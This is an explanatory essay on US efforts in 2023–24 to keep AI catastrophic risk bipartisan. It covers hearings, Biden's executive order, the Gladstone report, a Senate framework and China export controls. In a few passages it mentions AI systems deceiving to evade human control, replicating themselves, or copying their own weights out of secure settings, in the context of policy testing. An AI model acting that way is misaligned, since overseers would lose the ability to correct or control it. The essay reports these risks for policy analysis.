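# How Advocates Tried to Keep AI Catastrophic Risk Bipartisan in the United States, 2023–24

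## Why advocates feared that AI risk would become a party issue

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. A few computer scientists and philosophers had discussed it for decades before it reached Congress in 2023. There, the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is this risk) found senators of both parties willing to listen. Many in the community doubted that this would last, because they had just watched public health become a partisan fight. They feared that one party would likewise adopt the cause of AI safety, the other would come to oppose it, and the laws they wanted would never pass.

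### The letter, the statement and the hearings

The public campaign began with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

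The letter makes a broad case, with one paragraph covering propaganda, job losses and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. The footnotes cite *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass humans, and a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender and Gebru are leading figures in the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms from AI, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. That community already disagreed with the safety community about which dangers deserved attention.

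The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a much narrower text, followed two months later. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported on 30 May that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposes no policy, a politician of either party could have agreed to it. However, the one member of Congress near the top of the list is Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Bill McKibben, one of the country's best-known climate campaigners, appears further down.

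By then a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had opened its own series of hearings, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the first, on 16 May. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Blumenthal called the approach "very deeply and broadly bipartisan" and Hawley wondered whether generative AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham all supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

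The July hearing dealt more with catastrophe. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Blumenthal discusses experts' warnings of human extinction and suggests licences for high-risk development, outside testing and a new regulator. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields social media platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, described the hearing as the committee's fifth on AI that year and reported "bipartisan unanimity" about regulating the technology. That support did not extend to the pause, which Blumenthal said was not going to happen because the industry was in a gold rush, according to a forum post, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing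 AI X-risk*.

The senators agreed that Congress should act but worried about different dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described to them short-term risks such as bias, privacy and misinformation, medium-term risks of misuse as systems grow better at science, and a long-term threat to humanity from autonomous models. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2023) similarly distinguished current harms such as discrimination from catastrophes that could follow from misuse, unintended consequences or misaligned values. Hawley was concerned about workers, children, consumers and national security, and he especially feared a world in which two or three companies are governments unto themselves. He could say so freely because neither party yet had a fixed position. President Biden would not issue his executive order on AI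 for another three months. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that if Congress did not act soon, "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction."

### How an issue becomes partisan

The decay Klobuchar had in mind usually starts with leaders. A president or prominent legislator takes up a cause, and rivals find it useful to oppose it. Most voters have no time to study the issue, so they use the positions of politicians they trust as a guide. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. Supporters of each party then drift towards their leaders' side, a process known as partisan sorting. Interest groups make the division harder to undo. They give money, staff and research to the party that favours them, so a legislator who crosses over has to answer to donors and activists as well as colleagues.

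Two surveys taken before and after the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, show this process under way. The Clinton administration ran a media campaign for the treaty, conservative think tanks responded, and press coverage rose sharply. Overall support for action did not change, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans moved away from it. Better information does not seem to prevent this division, either. In swing-state polls from 2011, Democrats and Republicans who said they knew little about climate change held similar views, while well-informed Democrats and Republicans were far apart. One plausible reason is that people who follow an issue closely also hear more partisan cues.

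The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who wrote *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), describe how an issue can move from what they call a policy subsystem into macropolitics. Many issues sit inside a subsystem, where a few agencies, committees and interest groups settle things in technical language and policy changes in small steps. A crisis, a new moral story in the press or a social movement can pull an issue into macropolitics, where presidents, party leaders and the public take it up. Policy can then change suddenly, in either direction. This happened to gun control in the United States, which officials had treated mainly as crime prevention until the National Rifle Association, after a members' revolt at its 1977 convention, turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Since then states have moved in opposite directions,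 some adopting red-flag laws and wider background checks, others permitless carry.

AI safety advocates had published the letter and the statement to reach people beyond a circle of specialists, but that kind of publicity also draws an issue into party conflict. They could still influence framing, the choice of which features of an issue to stress so that an audience judges it by values it already holds. A conservative who first hears of AI risk as a matter of defence may judge it quite differently from one who first hears of it as a reason for a new federal regulator.

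### The environmental precedent

Advocates drew most on the example of American environmentalism. In 2024 the researcher Jeffrey Heninger published *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a series of forum posts based on his longer report. The series opens with evidence that the partisan divide over the environment is recent and unusually wide in America. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and Ronald Reagan called it a monumental achievement. In 1990 more than 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. In 1997 Democrats were 15 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect global warming to threaten their way of life; by 2021 the gap was over 50 points. A 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich economies found that the American divide was almost twice as wide as the next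 widest, and that seven had no significant divide. Those seven included France and South Korea, although their politics in general are about as partisan as America's.

Heninger concluded that particular people's choices explained this and that ideology could not. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied themselves with Democrats, above all Al Gore, who had led House hearings against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research. They did not seek a similar Republican ally while Republicans were still receptive. In 1989, fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition to fight climate policy. The coalition gained allies among conservative think tanks, though as late as 1996 most of those had no public position on the subject.

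Two legislative failures then gave opponents something to rally against. The first was the BTU tax of 1993, which taxed energy instead of carbon and exempted favoured industries. Clinton's administration dropped it, and opposing it helped Republicans win the House in 1994 for the first time in forty years. The second was the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate had voted unanimously against any treaty that bound rich countries and spared poor ones, but Gore flew to Japan to rescue one, and Clinton signed it without ever submitting it for ratification. After that, Congress passed far fewer major environmental laws, and presidents acted on their own authority and reversed one another's decisions. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, and Biden rejoined.

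Heninger drew advice for other movements from this history in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, the last post of the series, published by the research group AI Impacts. His most important rule was to make alliances with individuals and institutions in both parties, including congressional staffers and think-tank analysts, and to keep doing so after a split begins to show. He warned against flawed bills, because losing a fight over a bad bill helps the other side. He also warned against gradually taking on allies' other causes, because more people agree about the environment than about the environment, abortion and Israel together. He recommended working on local issues, where party leaders have often not signaled a position. The AI safety movement reminded him of environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, still young and with most of the public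 undecided.

### How far the comparison carries

Heninger himself cautioned against relying too heavily on a single case. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, posted on the forum LessWrong, was blunter. The reviewer would have rejected the report as an academic submission, objecting that Heninger had argued for his explanation by ruling out others and had never said what environmentalists should have done instead or what would have followed. The reviewer also found almost no evidence that the movement had courted only one side, and doubted that it could have produced a Republican counterpart to Al Gore. Heninger concedes in the report that nobody knows how far green groups had embraced social justice when the partisan split began, so this mission creep may have been more a consequence of partisanship than a cause.

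The reviewer also offered a rival theory, that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were each strong enough to win a party's support. On this theory, they clashed in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would badly hurt the companies. If this is right, being more polite and building better alliances would at most have delayed the conflict.

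For AI, the rival theory supports both a hopeful and a worrying reading. In 2023 the leading companies behaved very differently from the Global Climate Coalition. Their chief executives had signed the statement on extinction, and Altman had proposed licensing his own industry. But no binding rule yet threatened their revenue, and oil companies had also shown no strong preference between the parties before climate policy was imminent. Only a bill that imposed real costs on the AI companies could fairly test their goodwill.

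In other respects, AI safety started in a better position than environmentalism. Oil lies mostly in Republican-leaning states, which gave Republicans a reason to defend it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was also at least as hostile to big technology companies as any Democrat on his subcommittee. But the advice to focus on local issues hardly applies to AI. Early environmentalists had smog in Los Angeles and a burning river in Ohio, while loss of control of AI would be a global event, like climate change, and in 2023 nobody could point to an example of it. The environmental record is good evidence that a popular cause can split by party within a decade and suffer for it, but much weaker evidence that activists can prevent the split.

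### Whether politicisation could be avoided

In online discussions in 2023, some people who worried about AI catastrophe argued that trying to avoid a party fight was futile. They said every big issue splits along party lines, and challenged others to name one that had not. They expected AI to become political whether or not the safety community spoke up. Support from half the public would still be far more than the community had ever had, they argued, and the next year's news might win over the other half. They disagreed about which half to expect. Some thought conservatives already distrusted AI because ChatGPT's answers seemed to lean left. Others thought the left would be the better ally because, in their view, it usually gets what it wants in the end.

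The difficulty of naming an issue that escaped politicisation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people stop thinking of something as an issue once nearly everyone agrees about it. Politicisation is also a matter of degree. Heninger pointed out that in 1995, after the BTU tax and the Republican victory, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate science, so the issue could still become much more partisan.

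The main argument against relying on one party was that it could not supply enough votes to pass legislation. In 2023 Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and Republicans held the House. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and a treaty needs two-thirds. Advocates with one party's support might still get executive orders, but these could lapse when the White House changed hands, and a single lapse could allow a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for seeking support from both parties, but it does not show that the safety community had the means to keep it.

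Advocates tried to keep AI risk from becoming a party issue in four ways. They presented AI catastrophe as a national security threat, like those that defence and intelligence agencies already handle. They argued that safety measures would help the United States in its rivalry with China. They distanced themselves from AI ethics groups, whose work on bias many conservatives regarded as left-wing politics. And they recruited conservatives to persuade other conservatives.

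## Presenting AI catastrophe as a national-security problem

Advocates who presented AI catastrophe as a national-security problem warned that terrorists might use an AI model to design a biological or chemical weapon, or to learn how to build a dirty bomb. They also warned that hostile governments might automate their cyberattacks, and that spies might steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run their own copy without its maker's restrictions. They chose to say much less about loss of control, and less still about human extinction, even though many of them feared those outcomes most.

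### Why these dangers suited both parties

A politician can worry about terrorists using AI to get better weapons without believing that machines will ever outthink people. The enemy is human and usually foreign, and the government already has departments to stop such people. Leaders of both parties had also invested in biosecurity for two decades, and Covid-19 had made the threat of a pandemic plain to Americans, as the Future of Life Institute (2024) pointed out in a brief on AI and chemical and biological weapons.

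The brief also described an experiment by a company that used AI to search for new drugs. As part of a Swiss government laboratory's project, the company investigated how its software could be misused by setting it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000, including some known nerve agents. A legislator could quickly understand the experiment, but it showed that AI could help with only one step of an attack. Making any of the molecules would still have taken a chemist, ingredients and a laboratory.

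Testers can also check for this kind of danger more easily than for loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a type of rule under which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Its example is a model that could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators test for that ability by asking experts which steps matter most and checking whether the model, or a novice using it, can complete them. Testing for loss of control would require them to find out everything a model might do on its own, and nobody yet knew how.

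The list also kept regulation narrow. Republicans who suspected that AI rules would end up restricting speech had less reason to fear tests of whether a model could help make nerve agents, and Democrats who wanted to supervise large technology companies got some supervision. Loss of control had little appeal for either side, because the danger would come from an American company's own product and the obvious remedies, such as limits on training, would fall on American industry.

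### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). The 1950 law lets a president direct private industry for the country's defence, and it allowed Biden to demand information from AI companies without a vote in Congress.

The demand in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applies to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically, or use deception to evade human control. The order therefore included loss of control, but listed it after weapons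 and hacking, in language that would not surprise a defence official.

Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building such models or planned to. The companies had to describe their training plans, state who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, the results had to cover help with biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and the model's potential to replicate itself. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, but no company needed permission to train or release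 a model.

Advocates could describe the order's reporting rules to Republicans as purely a national-security measure, but the same order also contained much that conservatives disliked. In it, Biden committed his administration to advancing equity and civil rights, giving workers a say through collective bargaining, and holding developers accountable for unlawful discrimination.

Critics then objected to the use of the Defense Production Act itself. In a paper on the order, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that the testing and reporting rules rested on a Cold War defence law, although the order was a response to worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. On this view, Biden had used emergency powers for a social programme. Republican politicians more often complained about speech. Donald Trump promised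 to cancel the order to stop AI from being used to censor Americans, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called federal safety standards a "woke" plan to control speech.

Defenders of Biden's executive order on AI could reasonably reply to the legal objection that the section using the Defense Production Act only required companies to report information, mostly about weapons, hacking and theft. The political objection was harder to answer, because relying on the statute meant that no Republican had voted for the policy or had any stake in keeping it. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

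### The Gladstone report

While companies were preparing their first reports, Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefed officials on AI, was finishing a far more drastic plan for the State Department, which it delivered in February 2024. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, the department had commissioned the 247-page report in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract.

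Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who ran the firm, had been briefing officials since 2021. Many agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. Late that year the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had a mandate to address risks from new technologies. Their experience shows that national-security framing, apart from any persuasive effect, had the practical advantage of matching AI risk with an office that could put out a tender.

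Unlike most advocates of this approach, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) presented weaponisation and loss of control together in the executive summary of *Defense in Depth*. They described both as threats to national security and said that catastrophe could extend to human extinction. They took their measure of success from nuclear policy, where "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Their AI breakout timeline was the time someone starting from scratch would need to match the best existing system. As an example, they described rules that would make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions.

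Harris and his colleagues wanted the executive branch to start with interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, and to set up an observatory to track the technology. Congress would then create a new agency with the power to license AI development and make developers liable under civil and criminal law. Finally, an international agency would check that countries complied. According to TIME, the full report recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power, a limit the new agency might set just above what GPT-4 had needed. They also wanted the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for violators.

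The State Department's name helped the report get attention. The headline of Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, credited the warning to a report the department had commissioned. But the report's first page carried a disclaimer that its views were not the government's, and the department did not answer TIME's questions. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs without some outside shock. He said American policy set thresholds for extra monitoring but had never set limits that made training illegal.

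In June 2024 Gladstone AI repackaged its ideas as an AI National Security Policy Guide for Congress, which covered licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. Mark Beall, the third co-author and a former Defense Department official, had already left to found a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, which aimed to get a law passed by the end of that year. Congress passed none of these proposals. This is weak evidence of how milder proposals would have fared, since a ban on training would have met resistance however it was described. It does suggest that officials could believe a warning about the threat without supporting the proposed remedy.

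### The four senators' framework

On 16 April 2024, four U.S. senators sent a more modest proposal in a letter to Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and the three senators working with him on a plan for AI legislation. The four were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

The senators acknowledged disinformation, bias, fraud and job losses in their opening paragraph, but their framework would address only four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. To support their case, they cited statements by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the FBI director and a national laboratory, but no open letter about extinction. They also insisted that any new rules should let American companies keep their lead over foreign adversaries.

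The framework would cover only future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, that were either general-purpose or intended for work in fields such as bioengineering. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training began, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect their models from theft. They would also need a licence before releasing a model, and the body could decide how widely to allow its release. For example, it might allow a low-risk model to be released as open source but limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators did not decide which body should oversee the framework, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee modelled on the one that reviews foreign investment.

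The framework went further than Biden's order by requiring a licence, but it was narrower in that the evaluation would consider only the four risks and ignore the possibility that a model might escape its makers' control. Romney came closest to raising the larger fear. In the announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, he spoke of risks to "our humanity at large" before turning back to foreign adversaries and bad actors.

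The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since 2000, responded to the framework on 17 May. MIRI (2024) called it an excellent first step and asked the senators to add tests for model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to cause harm by its own actions, whatever its users intend. Such harm could occur while a company was still training a model or using it internally, so a check before release would come too late. Security rules meant to prevent theft would also need to stop a model from copying its own weights to somewhere less secure.

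The framework's threshold could also become outdated quickly. In its letter, MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could in two years match a model trained at the threshold while using an eighth of the computing power, and so fall well below it. MIRI therefore wanted the regulator to be free to change the number, and eventually to replace it with a direct measure of what models can do.

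The framework progressed slowly. In May, Schumer's group published its road map for AI legislation. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found that the road map and accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once. Romney told the reporter that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year because the Senate moves "as slow as molasses", especially in an election year. IBM was lobbying against licences and argued that courts should make companies pay for any harm they cause.

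Opposition to licensing also came from both parties. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described the main political division that month as one between people optimistic about regulation and people sceptical of it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one. So the security argument could prevent a party-line split and still leave the bill short of a majority.

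A small provision that needed no new regulator made more progress in Congress. California Democrats Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs proposed requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House Armed Services Committee included the requirement in the annual defence bill it advanced in May.

After the November election, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The announcement from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes a softer plan than the framework. A new office in the Commerce Department would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. Developers would evaluate their own models using a "take-home test" from the office. The bill lapsed when that Congress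 ended in January 2025, and Romney, who had not sought another term, left the Senate.

### Advice for a Republican administration

Between the election and Trump's inauguration, some people in the AI safety community advised their colleagues to rely more on this approach. They expected national security to dominate AI policy for the next four years, with economic interests close behind. They argued that safety projects would do best where safety and national security goals already overlapped: restrictions on AI that could help with weapons of mass destruction, closer monitoring of chip supply chains to catch smuggling, and better cybersecurity at AI laboratories. They also suggested building ties with the Defense Department, which had far more money than Commerce and which Republicans were less likely to cut.

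They also advised against pursuing a treaty devoted purely to AI safety, which they gave little chance because it would mostly restrict American companies and offered Trump no immediate benefit. They thought new projects should at least not oppose American security or economic interests outright. This advice went beyond vocabulary, because following it would have meant shelving the international limits that some in the community considered the only adequate protection. They described the outlook as mixed but thought both parties might still support many measures, since Republicans had said little specific about AI and their complaints about Biden's policy were mostly about bias and censorship.

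A few weeks after the 2025 inauguration, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that new language would not be enough. In 2023, he wrote, politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed expert help. Advocates could describe a national-security problem to a conservative and the power of big technology companies to a liberal, and neither had heard another version. By 2025, politicians believed they understood the subject, and many Republicans saw AI safety as a Biden administration goal. Politicians could also quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models that had divided the industry in 2024.

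Leicht illustrated this with the biblical conversion of Saul into Paul. If Paulus, head of AI security, asks Congress to limit open-source models and warns of loss of control, people will notice that he looks very like Saulus, the former head of AI safety. They will ask what has changed, and he cannot tell them that he changed his title because security sounds better to Republicans. Bipartisan support "has to be bought", Leicht wrote, and he thought a new name could work only after a real change in the agenda. He doubted that safety advocates had decided which of their policies to give up. They had added secure data centres and tough export controls to the old list, but that had not removed the political baggage.

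One reply, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, argued that reframing was necessary because outsiders heard only a plan for not being killed, which is a poor political slogan. Leicht could accept that and still ask what would follow the new slogan. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, offered a better defence in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. It observed that for some people "safety" had stretched to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. If so, a new name could remove a misunderstanding, and advocates who had only ever worried about weapons and runaway systems would be describing the same agenda more accurately.

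However, the group also explained that English speakers use "safety" for things that might be faulty, such as aircraft and reactors, and "security" where they fear an attack. By that definition, loss of control belongs under safety, because the danger begins with a fault in the system. A commenter on Leicht's article tried to make it a security problem by treating an uncontrolled AI system as a potential adversary of the state, much as Gladstone had done. That argument is coherent, but officials would have to accept the claim that the security list had allowed advocates to leave out.

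The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act only partly supports Leicht's argument. Its sponsors made concessions to win Republican support, dropping the licence requirement and adding a presumption of approval. The bill gained two Republican sponsors but did not become law. However, it was introduced in the last weeks of a Congress, when almost no new bill could have passed.

### Security and the lowering of safety thresholds

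Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a different objection, that the security argument could make AI less safe. They considered established military safety standards strict. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argued that AI companies and safety organisations were using talk of an arms race with China, and of existential risk, to justify putting AI into military systems that would not meet those standards.

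Khlaaf and Myers West took as their model for doing better Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that experts should estimate a danger and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers and regulators could then check a reactor against that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West found no such limit for AI. Without one, they wrote, companies had taken over terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" and loosened their meaning until almost any test would count.

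The policies of 2023 and 2024 partly fit this description. The four senators' proposal would have required "sufficient safeguards" without defining "sufficient." Biden's order called for guidelines for red-team tests but exempted AI that forms part of a national security system, where the stakes might be highest. Yet both documents asked companies to test civilian models more thoroughly than any law then required, and neither was an argument for arming the military with AI. The lower thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West feared came from a separate push to adopt the technology quickly. The main danger for advocates was that they were strengthening the authority of departments that also wanted to use AI. Whether this fed a race is a larger question.

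### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had founded the institute in 2023 to study the most advanced models. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on national-security threats and crime, and would drop its work on bias. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* linked the change to Britain's wish to attract technology investment, so the renaming was not simply a response to Washington.

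The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), a researcher at the security company HackerOne said that some safety work, such as stopping AI from generating images of child sexual abuse, appeared to be continuing. The institute also kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that the public would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, as had happened with rules for social media, even though AI safety also covered keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

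In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and examining foreign AI systems for risks. Lutnick also complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His complaint showed a limit of the national-security strategy that few advocates had foreseen. A Republican official could keep the security tests and still treat the security argument for regulation as a pretext.

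The White House made the same selection a month later. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes Trump's AI plan as removing regulations while prioritizing model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reported that Vice President JD Vance had written earlier that year that AI's risks were either overstated or difficult to avoid. So the administration accepted the advocates' list of threats but not their view that the companies needed binding rules.

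That position shifted only after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026, when the White House had to consider a new role for government in evaluating advanced models, CIO Dive reported. Trump signed an order that June under which companies may give the government early access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded. A classified process will decide which models the order covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which also observed that it omits the administration's earlier campaign against "woke" AI. The order forbids any licensing or preclearance requirement, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported, although two Republican senators had backed a licence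 for such models in April 2024.

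## Presenting safety as part of competition with China

Hostility to Beijing was one of the few views Republicans and Democrats still shared in 2023. When people debated online that year whether any issue could escape party politics, one participant named China, which both parties wanted to keep from growing more powerful. Advocates could hope that China-competition framing, which presents safety measures as helping the United States compete, would appeal to both parties.

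The same exchange gave reasons for caution. The participant's other example was support for Ukraine, but in a poll that June, more than four in ten Republicans said the United States was sending too much aid. An opponent replied that if rival countries refused to limit AI, America would have no choice but to keep up. People could cite fear of China both for and against a safety rule, so advocates had to explain why it was a reason to adopt one.

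### Chips, equipment and stolen models

Their oldest argument is that if the United States and its allies refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, Chinese developers will fall behind and fewer organisations will be able to build a dangerous system. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies, almost all in the United States and allied countries, make the machines that produce them. Officials can stop chips and machines at a border, but not an algorithm that anyone can download. The same reasoning supports laboratory security, because a spy who copies a model's weights no longer needs the chips that trained it.

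To someone worried about catastrophe, having few AI developers matters more than the rivalry with China, because governments can regulate five developers, or broker an agreement among them, more easily than fifty. A politician could support a measure that kept the number small simply because it also held China back.

Flynn (2020) wrote *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He argued that controls on general-purpose AI software would fail because companies give most of it away, and that chipmaking equipment was a much better target. American firms supplied 47 per cent of the world market for this equipment, Japanese firms 30 per cent and Dutch firms 17 per cent. A single company made the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and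 sold a few dozen a year at $116 million each.

Flynn warned against broad controls on chips until controls on the equipment used to make them were in place. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the builders used Chinese ones, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Because of the ban, Chinese chip designers gained money and experience that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

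The argument also leaves out catastrophic risk from American companies, which in 2023 were the closest to building dangerous systems. Export controls limit who can build such systems abroad, but they did not restrict what these companies could train.

### Where the October 2022 controls came from

Export controls on China already existed by 2023, so advocates did not have to win them. On 7 October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. According to *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the government aimed to limit China's access to chips with potential military uses, its supercomputers and its ability to manufacture advanced chips.

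People concerned with catastrophic risk had already helped to start a think tank that tied national security to democracies' lead in AI. Open Philanthropy (2019), which funds work on global catastrophic risks, recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. CSET's first head, Jason Matheny, was a former director of the intelligence agencies' research arm. He had also studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the month of the grant, CSET wrote to the Commerce Department about export controls. Its letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), warned of "substantial risks to national and global security" if democracies lost their lead in AI.

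The researchers in Oxford and Washington knew one another's work. In his brief, Flynn thanks Matheny, his CSET colleague Saif Khan, and Jade Leung, who had recently co-written *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019). Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Oxford institute on the tools the American government could use to shape AI. Its acknowledgments include Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy.

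Several of these people then went into government. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra among those who joined the Biden administration by 2021. Chris McGuire also joined, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which had recommended export controls. Officials began work on equipment controls during the presidential transition. They later extended the plan to AI chips with the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who brought the departments together.

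The legal method came from Donald Trump's first administration. In 2019 the administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, but this had little effect because suppliers could ship to Huawei from outside the United States. In 2020 it turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had found a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that Trump had shown the government had the tools to use it.

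No one has documented that officials imposed the controls to prevent an AI catastrophe, though critics on the left made roughly that charge in 2023. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account from 2025, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of managing AI by managing the hardware, which first became popular among people working on alignment. The essay establishes that the administration shared this idea and some personnel with them. But the administration publicly justified the controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation, and Sullivan said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The only evidence linking Buchanan, Chhabra and McGuire to concerns about catastrophic risk is where they had worked.

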